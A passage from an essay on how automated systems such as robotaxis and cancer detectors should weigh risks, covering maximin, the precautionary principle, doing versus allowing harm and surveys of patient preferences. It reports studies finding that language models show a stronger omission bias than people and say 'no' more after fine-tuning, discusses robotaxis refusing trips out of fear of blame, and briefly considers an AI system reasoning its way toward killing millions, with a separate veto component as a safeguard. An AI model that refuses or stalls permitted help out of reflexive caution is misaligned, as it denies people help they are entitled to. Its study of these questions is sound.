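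Lee-Stronach also discusses putting a ceiling on how much good can count, which would avoid the need to round. In an example from Barrington's thesis, killing someone scores −10 million and all other benefits together can never exceed 1,000, so no benefit can justify a chance of killing above one in 10,000. But problems arise near a ceiling. If saving lives also has a ceiling, a charity president who is about to save five million people should prefer an extra dollar to saving one more life. A ceiling of 1,000 on a robotaxi service's total benefits would also stop the fleet, because each trip's risk would subtract 10 points and the company could justify no more than 100 trips.

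### Judging by the worst case

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It takes no account of how likely that outcome is, whereas even a very risk-averse traveller gives some weight to the likelihood of disaster. John Rawls relied on the rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that people who didn't know what place they would have in society would choose its principles by comparing the worst position each would allow.

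Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, objects that nobody could live by the maximin rule. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight to get there. Because dying in a plane crash is worse than having a poor job, maximin requires staying in New York, however safe the flight and however good the work in Chicago. Harsanyi argues that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street or drive over a bridge.

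Harsanyi simplifies the example by assuming that the New Yorker has no chance of dying at home. Without that assumption, death is the worst outcome of both options, and maximin can't choose between them. Decisions about cars and cancer tests often have the same problem. A passenger can die in floodwater or on the detour, and a patient can die of a missed tumour or of complications from an unnecessary operation. Maximin favours caution in these cases only if the chooser overlooks the possible death from the cautious option.

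Harsanyi concedes that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but only where weighing the outcomes by probability would work about as well. Critics of this weighing can reply that sometimes nobody has probabilities worth using.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with possible dangers, especially to health and the environment, before the evidence is complete. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures because full scientific certainty is lacking. Stronger versions would stop an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

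The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has few objections to the mild version of the precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that the strong version forbids every option, including inaction, because each carries some risk of serious harm. A regulator who holds back a new medicine for years of trials protects people from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it treats. Taken literally, the strong version forbids both approving the medicine and delaying it. Sunstein thinks it seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Someone who applies it to a robotaxi at a flooded street may think about the car getting stuck in the water and forget that the passenger still needs to get home.

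In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner limits the principle to conditions under which Rawls thought maximin was reasonable. Decision-makers should guard against the worst case when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes far-fetched disasters. Harsanyi's example of crossing the street doesn't meet these conditions, because people have a fair idea of how dangerous it is to cross and often care a good deal about reaching the other side. But applying the conditions already involves a kind of weighing, since it requires deciding how much people care about the gains.

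Daniel Steel answers the charge of paralysis more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Anyone who invokes the principle has to specify how serious the harm must be, how strong the evidence must be and what precaution should follow. The precaution must also be consistent, meaning that the same version of the principle doesn't count against it. Among consistent precautions, decision-makers should prefer those with the lowest costs.

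Suppose a health service proposes a biopsy for everyone because it wants to prevent every possible death from cancer, however weak the evidence. A biopsy might also kill someone, so the same standard counts against the proposal. If the service acts only on risks of death above one in 1,000, it can recommend biopsies for people with suspicious scans, provided the biopsies are safer than that. Steel's test removes the contradiction, but the service still has to choose the figure, which helps determine when it acts, much as the exchange rate does in the threshold formula.

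### When a hard limit is the better rule

A designer who rejects absolute constraints can still use hard limits, because weighing each case separately can go wrong, and a fixed rule may do better across all the cases a system handles.

Irreversible harm is one reason to use such a rule. Driving into floodwater can drown a passenger who could usually have made up for arriving late. Waiting also keeps the choice open, because the water may go down or someone may measure it. This supports a limit for a flooded road, as long as the passenger doesn't set off into the same water in another car. It gives much less support to a limit for a cancer test, where both errors can do permanent damage, because a missed tumour can spread and a surgeon can't put back a healthy organ.

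Fixed rules are also attractive when probability estimates are unreliable. Barrington applies this to an AI system that concludes it should kill millions of people. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a fault that leads to this conclusion is one in 1,000, while the chance that the killing would be right is one in a billion. Once the system reaches the conclusion, a fault is a million times as likely as a correct judgement. Its engineers would do better to forbid the act in advance than to rely on the system's calculation.

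The same reasoning applies more weakly to floods. Cameras and lidar are poor at judging water, so a planner that rates an unmeasured flood as safe may well be wrong, though many such floods really are shallow puddles. Researchers can measure a cancer test's error rates on thousands of people. The estimates may still be poor for rare cancers or for groups the trials left out, but a health service usually has enough evidence to weigh the errors.

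Hard limits can also be easier to check. *The Harsanyi-Rawls debate* notes that even Harsanyi thought Rawls's worst-case approach easier to apply than utilitarian weighing, because it needs less information. An inspector can much more easily test whether a car ever enters water of unknown depth than whether it has weighed 10,000 crossings correctly. Barrington suggests a design that would help: one part of the system proposes actions, and a separately trained part vetoes those with unacceptable risks.

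Barrington would also have trainers penalise a system for prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient survives. By that standard, a car that drives into water of unknown depth fails even if it comes out the other side. For a cancer test, however, ease of checking is no reason to prefer a ban. A threshold based on an exchange rate is just as easy to inspect, because it is a single number and a trial can measure the errors it produces.

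People can also argue a system out of its caution. A user with a persuasive story may sway a chatbot that weighs each request, and a passenger who claims to be a surgeon on the way to an emergency might sway a car. Barrington's rule is meant to hold even against arguments that are correct by the system's own standards. An AI system might work out that replacing humanity with happier beings would increase total wellbeing. Its designers could try to prevent that conclusion by training it to believe that humans are uniquely valuable, but new evidence might undermine that belief, while a duty not to kill would still hold.

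Nobody can talk a cancer classifier out of a result in this way, but managers may want fewer alarms when the clinics are full, just as a robotaxi company may want to reopen flooded streets after a week of lost fares. Both organisations could require a safety board to approve any change to the threshold. The board could still set the threshold by weighing the errors, but managers could not change it on their own when it suited them.

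Most of these reasons support a firm rule against driving into water of unknown depth. They don't support excluding a whole district, as some of Waymo's restrictions did, because the dry streets there have no floodwater to misjudge. The rule should also no longer apply once a gauge or a better sensor can measure the depth, since the car can then estimate the risk of driving through and compare it with the risk of the detour.

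Forbidding a cancer detector ever to miss a cancer, or ever to raise a false alarm, would make it useless. But it makes sense to forbid doctors to remove an organ because of a screening alarm alone when a scan or biopsy could first confirm the cancer. The extra test usually does far less harm than an unnecessary operation, and a hospital can check its records to see whether surgeons followed the rule.

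## Harm the system causes and harm it fails to prevent

Some people would rather a cancer detector miss a cancer than raise a false alarm, even if the two errors did equal damage, because they think injuring a healthy person is worse than failing to help a sick one.

1. Causing harm is worse than failing to prevent an equal harm.
2. A false alarm causes harm, because it leads to needless procedures.
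3. A missed case only fails to prevent harm.

It follows that, other things being equal, a detector should miss a cancer rather than raise a false alarm. But a missed cancer usually does far more damage than a biopsy, so even if the argument is sound, it only adds some weight to the case against false alarms. Suppose that, judging by damage alone, we count a missed cancer as 30 false alarms, then double the weight of any harm the detector causes. A missed cancer now counts as 15 false alarms, and the threshold for an alarm rises from a 3.2% chance of cancer to 6.25%. In the invented screening programme, Setting B, which raises more alarms, would still be slightly better than Setting A, but A would be better if caused harm had triple weight.

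### Why causing harm might be worse

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compares two people who can each save five lives by killing one person. The driver of a runaway tram can steer it away from five men and onto a track with one. A judge can stop rioters from killing five hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people think the driver should steer and the judge should refuse. Foot explains the difference by arguing that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone either way and should injure as few as possible, but the judge would have to injure one person to help others.

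Another of Foot's cases is closer to cancer screening, which helps some patients by a method that injures others as a side effect. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but this releases deadly fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. The sixth patient's death would be an unwanted side effect, yet Foot thinks making the gas is quite different from giving a scarce drug to five patients instead of one.

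Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, bases the distinction on rights. If other people could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. Quinn argues that causing a harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent one, but he accepts that unjustified harms of both kinds may be equally bad. A company that lets cancers go undetected for no good reason may therefore deserve as much blame as one that causes needless operations.

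Kagan (1989), in *The limits of morality*, argues that nobody can defend a coherent constraint against doing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports that critics such as Kagan doubt that any account of the distinction can both match ordinary judgements and show why it matters. One natural account is that an agent causes a harm if it would not have happened had the agent never existed. Kagan's counterexample is a king who refuses to feed his younger brother, who would have inherited the throne and eaten well if the king had never existed. By this test, the king causes his brother's starvation, although he only allows it. Similarly, a detector that missed a fatal tumour would cause the patient's death if it had replaced a radiologist who would have seen the tumour.

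Philosophers have proposed subtler accounts of the difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it, and few people would think it acceptable to frame an innocent man just because the difference is hard to define. Causing harm may well be worse, but the victims in Foot's examples gain nothing from the act that kills them, whereas everyone who comes for screening might benefit. In the invented programme, moving from Setting A to Setting B gives each person a 0.3% chance of having a cancer found that A would have missed, and a 4.5% chance of an extra false alarm. A person can reasonably accept that trade for herself. Similarly, nobody thinks a surgeon should leave a burst appendix untreated to avoid causing the harm of an operation, because the operation prevents worse harm to the same patient.

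This reply is weaker when one threshold covers people with very different risks. In a group where only one person in 1,000 has cancer, Setting B adds about 150 false alarms for each extra cancer it finds. If the programme uses B for everyone because it suits older people, younger people suffer injuries mainly for the benefit of others, which puts them closer to the position of Foot's sixth patient. Separate thresholds for younger and older people would remove most of the problem.

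### When a miss does more than fail to help

A detector's makers can still be responsible for a death from a tumour it missed. Defenders of the third premise point out that the tumour kills the patient and the detector does not, but failing to prevent a harm can be part of what causes it. If a neighbour promises to water houseplants and lets them die of drought, the neighbour is partly the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bennett, Kagan and Quinn for the view that allowing a harm can involve causing it, even though Quinn defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm and the other two attack it.

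The makers have also taken on a duty to find cancer. Foot notes that a parent who lets a child starve can be as guilty of murder as one who uses poison, and that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the play rather than allowing it to be spoiled. But she adds that even the strictest duty to help counts for less than the duty not to injure, since parents may not commit murder to feed their starving children. The duty to find cancer therefore makes a miss worse, but not as bad as an injury. How much worse depends on what the makers promised. If they told a hospital plainly that the test finds three cancers in ten, they have not broken their word when it misses the other seven.

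A negative result can also cause harm. A woman with a lump may cancel her doctor's appointment because a test found nothing, just as someone might skip a blood-pressure check because a watch gave no alert. Philosophers compare such cases to removing a safety net. In an example from Jeff McMahan, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a firefighter puts a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away, which counts as killing the jumper. McMahan thinks that removing protection is more like letting someone die if the person removing it also provided it and would have to keep providing it. The test did not provide the woman's appointment, which was her own protection, so a false negative that leads her to cancel it comes close to doing harm.

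Even someone who cares only about the harm a detector causes must therefore count some of its misses. If one in ten of the patients it misses would have seen a doctor in time without it, its misses harm 50 people at Setting A and 20 at Setting B.

The premise about false alarms also has a weakness, because patients agree to the follow-up. Quinn's right protects people against unwanted harm. A patient who understands that most alarms are false and still chooses a biopsy has decided for herself what happens to her body. Her consent counts for much less if the doctor tells her only that "the test found cancer". Under Setting B, the doctor would need to explain that about 14% of alarms are real. Consent to a biopsy also doesn't cover the anxiety beforehand or the delay to other patients in the queue.

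With these corrections, the argument justifies giving some extra weight to injuries that follow false alarms, especially when patients are poorly informed or have little to gain, but it doesn't justify a general preference for missing cancers.

### A car that refuses a trip to hospital

Suppose a man with chest pain calls a robotaxi during a storm. The car might hit somebody if it comes, but would only fail to help him if it refuses. If causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, that is a reason to refuse.

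A case in Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* seems to support this. A driverless car is taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road when it comes to a trapped pedestrian. It can run over the pedestrian or stop, and if it stops, the passenger will die. Woollard thinks the car must stop, and that the best explanation is a constraint against doing harm that protects pedestrians from machines as well as from human drivers.

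The storm is different because the harm to pedestrians is very unlikely. If the trip had a one-in-100,000 chance of killing a pedestrian, and waiting for an ambulance raised the man's chance of dying by two percentage points (both figures are invented), then refusing in 100,000 such cases would save one pedestrian and let 2,000 more patients die. Anyone defending refusal on these numbers would have to hold that causing one death is worse than allowing 2,000.

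Woollard also gives a reason why machines have less excuse than people for failing to help. On her account, people may often allow harm because their bodies and belongings are theirs, and would not really be theirs if anyone in need could always claim them. A driverless car doesn't own its body in this way, and if it has no passengers, requiring it to help gives no one a claim on another person's body. Helping may cost the company money or damage a vehicle, but a regulator could make accepting those losses a condition of letting the cars on the road. The same reasoning applies to a cancer detector, because reporting a possible cancer places no burden on the detector.

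Once the man is in the car, his safety is at stake whether the car continues or stops, and he may prefer the risk of a crash to the risk of arriving late. He is also relying on the car. If it refuses his call, he can ring for an ambulance, but if it accepts and then stops halfway, he has lost the time since he called. An operator that expects its cars to turn back in heavy rain should say so before the trip begins.

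### What carries over from criminal law

The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes a false conviction as bad as ten false acquittals. By the threshold formula, a court should then convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. A doctor who thinks a missed cancer is as bad as 15 false alarms should act when the probability of cancer is above 6.25%.

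Part of the case for Blackstone's ratio does apply to medicine. An institution that locks up an innocent person or operates on a healthy one has itself injured someone who needed nothing from it. People also need to be able to trust such institutions. If healthy people expect screening to lead to needless surgery, they will avoid it.

Other reasons for the ratio are specific to punishment. A conviction publicly condemns someone as a wrongdoer, which a false medical alarm doesn't do. Governments can use false convictions to silence opponents, and a high standard of proof makes this harder. Defendants can't refuse a prison sentence the way patients can refuse a biopsy. Convicting the wrong person may also leave the real culprit free, so one mistake can produce both errors, whereas a false cancer alarm doesn't usually cause doctors to miss someone else's tumour.

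Courts and cancer detectors also differ in who suffers from a miss. A guilty man who is acquitted benefits, and any harm he goes on to do falls on others, whereas a missed cancer harms the patient. A defendant therefore has every reason to want a high threshold for conviction, but a patient has reasons to fear both misses and false alarms.

Criminal law doesn't use Blackstone's ratio at every stage. Police can open an investigation on much weaker evidence than a court needs to convict. A screening alarm is more like the start of an investigation, and removing an organ is more like carrying out a sentence. The comparison therefore supports requiring strong evidence for major surgery but much less for another scan.

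### Many small harms and one grave harm

Counting false alarms against missed cancers assumes that enough small harms can outweigh a large one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a case in which this seems wrong. Equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him now only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes; otherwise he must wait an hour until the match ends.

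Scanlon thinks they should free Jones immediately, however many people are watching. He judges moral principles by the objections that individuals could raise to them, and no viewer's objection to missing part of a match is nearly as strong as Jones's objection to another hour of shocks. Scanlon is more willing to let numbers count when the smaller harms are also serious, such as paralysis compared with death.

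If a false alarm is a minor harm, like missing part of a match, no number of false alarms could outweigh a death from cancer. This is a reason to design a system that raises more alarms, whereas the argument about causing harm is a reason to design one that raises fewer. Someone who accepts both arguments still has to decide how much weight to give each.

Alastair Norcross defended the opposite view a year earlier in *Comparing Harms* (1997), and his reasoning also serves as a reply to Scanlon. A lower speed limit would save lives, but few people think governments must impose one when the main drawback is longer journeys. They seem to accept that enough small inconveniences can outweigh some deaths. Norcross also imagines a chain of harms from death to a headache, each slightly less serious than the one before. If enough cases of each harm are worse than one case of the harm before it, then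 enough headaches are worse than a death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which step fails or deny that "worse than" is transitive.

Scanlon's defenders can answer the example of speed limits without adding up inconveniences across people. Each driver gains from faster roads and accepts a small increase in risk, so the policy may be in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be hurt. Jones, by contrast, is already in pain and gets nothing from the match. Choosing a detector's threshold is more like setting a speed limit than leaving Jones under the equipment, because nobody yet knows whose cancer the detector will miss. A person deciding whether to be screened can weigh a small chance of a missed cancer against a larger chance of a false alarm.

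Some false alarms also cause serious harm. The median patient in the bowel-scan survey accepted thousands of false alarms in exchange for one extra cancer found, and several of those false alarms would lead to a perforated bowel. Even someone who ignores the weeks of anxiety that false alarms cause has to compare those injuries with the missed cancer.

### Omission bias

Some preferences for inaction have little to do with moral principle and reflect omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from inaction. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and how many deaths per 10,000 they would accept from a vaccine that prevented it. Anyone who wanted to give a child the best chance of survival should have accepted any number below 10. Many people set a much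 lower limit, and those who were reluctant accepted about 5 on average, which means they treated a death from the vaccine as roughly twice as bad as a death from flu.

Other psychologists have questioned how well such answers measure a bias. A parent who defends the lower limit by appealing to the duty not to injure has a weak case here, because the same child faces both risks and the vaccine lowers the total. Ritov and Baron also found that people were more reluctant to vaccinate when the risk was ambiguous, which suggests that discomfort with uncertainty is part of the reason.

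Language models can show the same tendency. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with people in a series of studies, two of which used samples of 285 and 474 people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives a simple version of the test, in which someone is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. A model shows the bias if it answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call. The models showed a stronger bias than people did. According to PsyPost, the models showed it strongly in everyday dilemmas, while the human participants did not.

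Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, ran a larger test with 218 pairs of questions and eight models. In one pair, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In the first question, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the model must decide whether to give it. In the second, the friend is about to act, and the model must decide whether to intervene. The table shows how often models from three families chose inaction both times.

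| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 55.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3.1 | 49.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27.4% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o-mini chose inaction both times in 45.0% of pairs, and Gemini-2.0-Flash did so in 6.3%. Gemini showed the opposite bias more often, choosing action both times in 22.7% of pairs.

These rates are higher than they would be for typical dilemmas. Lee and colleagues selected questions on which simulated moral philosophers disagreed. The eight models averaged about 30% on those questions and 17% on a random sample from the whole pool. In Lee and colleagues' test, "no" also always meant inaction. Cheung and colleagues found that models have a separate bias in answering yes-or-no questions, so some of the apparent omission bias may be a tendency to answer "no". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*,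 found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. Most of the models tested are also well behind the best systems of late 2026.

Choosing inaction twice isn't always a mistake. Someone who thinks killing is harder to justify than letting die might consistently refuse to order the deer's death and also refuse to interfere with it. The choice is harder to defend in a medical example from Lee and colleagues. A model might advise a patient to go ahead with an operation that is already scheduled, but advise the same patient not to schedule it if it isn't. The risks and benefits are the same, and no moral principle makes it matter whether the operation is already scheduled. Hospitals that use such a model could ask it about each case both ways and send the case to a doctor when the answers conflict.

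### Who gets the blame

Fear of blame can also move a threshold. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes an experiment, led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. They read about radiologists being sued, one for missing a brain bleed and one for missing a chest abnormality. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem.

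Jurors blamed radiologists more often when the AI had found an abnormality that the radiologist missed. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, reports that 72.9% of jurors found against the radiologist in such cases. According to the podcast Code & Cure, radiologists gained little protection when the AI had missed the problem too. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors were less severe when they were told the AI's error rates. That makes sense, because ignoring an alarm is more excusable if most alarms are false.

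A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gave 282 people a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when there had been two reviews, although the mistake and the patient's injury were the same. Both experiments used short written cases, whereas jurors in a real trial would hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to actual verdicts, but the differences between groups show what people are inclined to blame.

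These attitudes could push a designer towards either error. Suppose that radiologists in the invented programme wrongly dismiss one in ten of the detector's true alarms.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the detector misses | 500 | 200 |
| Cancers it flags but radiologists dismiss | 50 | 80 |
| Total missed | 550 | 280 |

Setting B leaves about half as many cancers undetected, but it produces more of the cases that jurors punish most severely. A hospital that mainly fears lawsuits might therefore choose A, which would leave 270 more patients undiagnosed. The detector's manufacturer, by contrast, has an incentive to lower the threshold until the detector flags nearly everything, because almost any missed cancer will then look like the radiologist's fault. Radiologists who fear blame for ignoring an alarm may then order a biopsy after every alarm.

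A robotaxi company faces a more one-sided incentive. It can expect a lawsuit and perhaps a recall if its car hits someone on the way to hospital, but if the car refuses the trip and the patient dies at home, people will probably blame the illness. Fear of blame therefore makes the company too ready to refuse, even if its engineers have no moral objection to driving.

One way to separate fear of blame from concern about harm is to ask what the designer would do if nobody could be sued. New Zealand's accident scheme compensates many patients for treatment injuries without requiring them to prove fault. If a hospital would lower its cancer detector's threshold under such a scheme, fear of lawsuits had been keeping the threshold too high, and the hospital had been missing patients' cancers to protect itself legally.

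## Whose attitude to risk the system should follow

*Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) describes a case in which an AI system was more risk averse than the person it advised. A woman had a mammogram that showed nothing alarming apart from a minor imaging problem. A needle biopsy found no cancer, but the image was still slightly fuzzy, and the system recommended a surgical test. She got a second medical opinion and declined the test. Twenty-five years later she was still free of cancer, and Paté-Cornell says her decision turned out to be right.

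Her choice may have been a good one, but her good health is very weak evidence for that. Suppose that 2% of women with her results had cancer. Of every 100 who declined surgery, 98 would not have had cancer, and they would probably be pleased with their decision however unwise it was. If 10% had cancer, 90 would probably still be pleased. Whether she chose well depends on how likely cancer was on the evidence she had, how much an early diagnosis would have helped, and how much harm the surgery was likely to do. By that standard, a woman who declined surgery and later died of cancer might also have chosen well.

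The patient had information about her health and her family's medical history that the system lacked, and she was more willing to live with a small chance of cancer. Suppose the system recommends surgery above a 2% chance of cancer and puts hers at 3%. If her family history lowers the chance to 1%, the system should change its advice as soon as someone enters that history. But if the chance really is 3% and she would accept surgery only above 5%, more data will not settle the disagreement. The system has to use her threshold or leave the decision to her.

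Her threshold might be higher because she dreads surgery more than most people do, or because of her attitude to risk, which is how much she would sacrifice on average to avoid a bad outcome. Paté-Cornell expresses every outcome in dollars and measures risk aversion as −U″/U′, or how sharply a person's utility function U bends. The function U(x) = −e^(−ax), with x in millions of dollars, has the same risk aversion, a, at every value of x.

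Suppose that surgery is as bad as losing 20,000 dollars for certain, and that declining it brings a 1% chance of something as bad as losing a million. Declining then costs 10,000 dollars on average. Someone with risk aversion a finds that gamble as bad as a certain loss, in millions of dollars, of

(1/a) × ln(0.99 + 0.01eᵃ).

If a is 1, this comes to about 17,000 dollars, so the patient should decline surgery. If a is 2, it comes to about 31,000, so she should have it. Two such patients could agree about every probability and price and still choose differently, without either making a mistake. In the threshold formula, greater risk aversion appears as a larger M. Most people are risk averse to some degree. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) cites lottery experiments in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse.

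However, risk aversion doesn't always favour more tests, because the surgery that can follow a test can also go wrong. In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, risk-averse women had 46% higher odds of choosing no screening.

### Reporting a probability instead of a verdict

A designer could try to stay out of the patient's decision by having the system report only the probability of cancer. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can do this. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that scientists accept or reject hypotheses even though evidence never completely proves them. So they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic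 ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can say how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. The same hypothesis may matter to several decisions, and no single verdict would suit them all. A 4% chance of cancer may justify another scan but not an operation. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who announces a probability of 4% has accepted a hypothesis about the probability. Jeffrey thought having a degree of belief in a hypothesis was different from accepting a claim about its probability.

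Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists make choices that favour one error or the other long before they calculate a probability. In one of her examples, from research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, pathologists examined the same liver slides and disagreed about which ones showed malignant tumours. If they count the borderline slides as malignant, dioxins will look more dangerous. Douglas thinks values can help to settle how much evidence is enough but can't replace the evidence.

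The makers of a cancer detector face the same choice when they label its training data. Suppose that of 1,000 patients with very similar scans, 60 clearly have cancer, 900 clearly do not, and 40 have borderline growths. A detector trained to count the borderline growths as cancer will report a 10% chance, and one trained to count them as harmless will report 6%. A patient who would have a biopsy if the chance were at least 6.25% will have one with the first detector but not the second, although both are well calibrated to their labels. Reporting separate probabilities for clear and borderline cancers would leave much of that choice to the patient.

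A user who is given a probability can make her own choice when she understands it, has time to think about it and bears most of the consequences. Paté-Cornell's patient met these conditions with a doctor's help, and many people would need similar help. Pearce, Carter and colleagues surveyed 802 Australians eligible for breast screening for *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2025). Only 16% knew that screening calls back about 500 of every 10,000 women, of whom about 60 have cancer, and 19% knew that another eight or nine in every 10,000 are diagnosed with breast cancer within two years of a clear result. A doctor can explain these figures in a few minutes, so ignorance of them is a reason to inform patients rather than to decide for them.

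When a system has to act within seconds, the user can't choose how to weigh the risks. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that the system detected something ahead 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept reclassifying it as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It alerted the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled one automatic braking system and installed another that delayed hard braking by a second, partly to avoid false alarms. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, who was formally in control but had too little time after the alert to weigh a false alarm against a pedestrian's life.

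A screening programme has more time, but if it pays for follow-up scans, it still needs a cut-off for who qualifies.

### What patients say they would accept

The programme could ask the public where to put the cut-off. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) asked 1,018 British adults to choose between imaginary screening programmes, or no screening, after reading what each would do for 1,000 people over a lifetime. About two-thirds belonged to a group that would probably choose screening even if it prevented no cancers and no deaths. About a quarter weighed the benefits against the harms. The published results imply that participants in one sample would accept, on average, about 130 false alarms to prevent one death, and those in the other about 155, though the study doesn't give these figures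 itself.

The women in the ovarian cancer survey accepted 205 false alarms for each death avoided. They had read that about 3% of false alarms would lead to unnecessary surgery, so they were accepting about six needless operations for each death avoided. That survey also cites two older ones on breast cancer, one by Sicsic and colleagues and the American survey by Schwartz and colleagues described earlier.

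| Survey | Published | False alarms accepted per death avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Dennison and colleagues | 2026 | About 130 to 155 |
| *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* | 2025 | 205 |
| Sicsic and colleagues | 2018 | 48 |
| Schwartz and colleagues | 2000 | 500 or more (63% of women); 10,000 or more (37%) |

The answers differ by a factor of about 200, but much of that probably comes from how the researchers asked. Schwartz and colleagues asked women directly how many false alarms per death averted were reasonable, and it is easy to approve of a large number when you give up nothing for it. In the other three studies, researchers inferred the number from choices in which fewer false alarms could mean more deaths, and their figures differ only by a factor of about four. Even that range is too wide to settle real disputes. The American mammography schedule,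 for example, produces roughly 170 false alarms per death averted, which would be acceptable if the limit were 205 but not if it were 155 or 48.

The two newest surveys also imply how many false alarms people consider as bad as one missed cancer. The number was about 10 to 12 for Dennison's participants and about 79 for the women in the ovarian survey. Both figures are too low for setting a threshold, because participants saw the number of deaths separately and so had less reason to count them as part of the harm of a miss. If one missed cancer in ten led to a death that screening would have prevented, the figures from Dennison and colleagues would rise to between 22 and 28, enough to favour Setting B over Setting A in the invented screening programme.

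Patients and doctors also disagree, and which group accepts more false alarms varies between studies. In the bowel-scan survey by Boone and colleagues, patients accepted more than professionals did. *Preferences for multi-cancer tests (MCTs) in primary care* found the reverse among 1,005 members of the public and 251 general practitioners in England. The public would accept a 4% fall in the share of clear results that were correct if the share of alarms that were real rose by 12.5%. The doctors wanted a rise of 32.5% for the same fall, so they gave relatively more weight to missed cancers.

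All these answers depend on people understanding the questions and acting as they say they would. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* describes a survey in which at least half the participants said they would always attend screening, even with six overdiagnosed cancers for every death avoided, but only a third could pick out the definition of overdiagnosis. Dennison and colleagues' model predicted that between 9% and 50% of people would attend a programme like Britain's breast screening, whereas about 70% of those invited do. A programme can use such surveys to rule out extreme thresholds, but not to set a precise one. It also can't treat high attendance as proof that its threshold is good, since most people seem willing to attend whatever the harms.

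### One choice or a hundred thousand

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks on whose behalf an automated system makes its choices. It might act for the person who would otherwise have decided, such as a driver, or for the company or regulator that controls how thousands of such systems behave. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem and shows that the answer can change what the system ought to do.

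In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Going to the second saves more people on average, but many human coordinators would choose the first, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. The table shows what happens if an automated centre makes the same choice repeatedly and the outcomes are independent.

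| Number of rescues | Saved by always taking the certain option | Saved on average by always taking the gamble | Chance that the gamble saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 6% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |

A coordinator who faces the choice once has an even chance of doing worse by gambling, but a designer who decides 100 such choices in advance is almost certain to save more people by gambling on all of them. The designer would have to be extremely risk-averse to refuse.

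Thoma's other main example is a self-driving car approaching someone stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. A driver might stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. The chance that staying in lane would turn out better over all those cases is only about one in 10,000.

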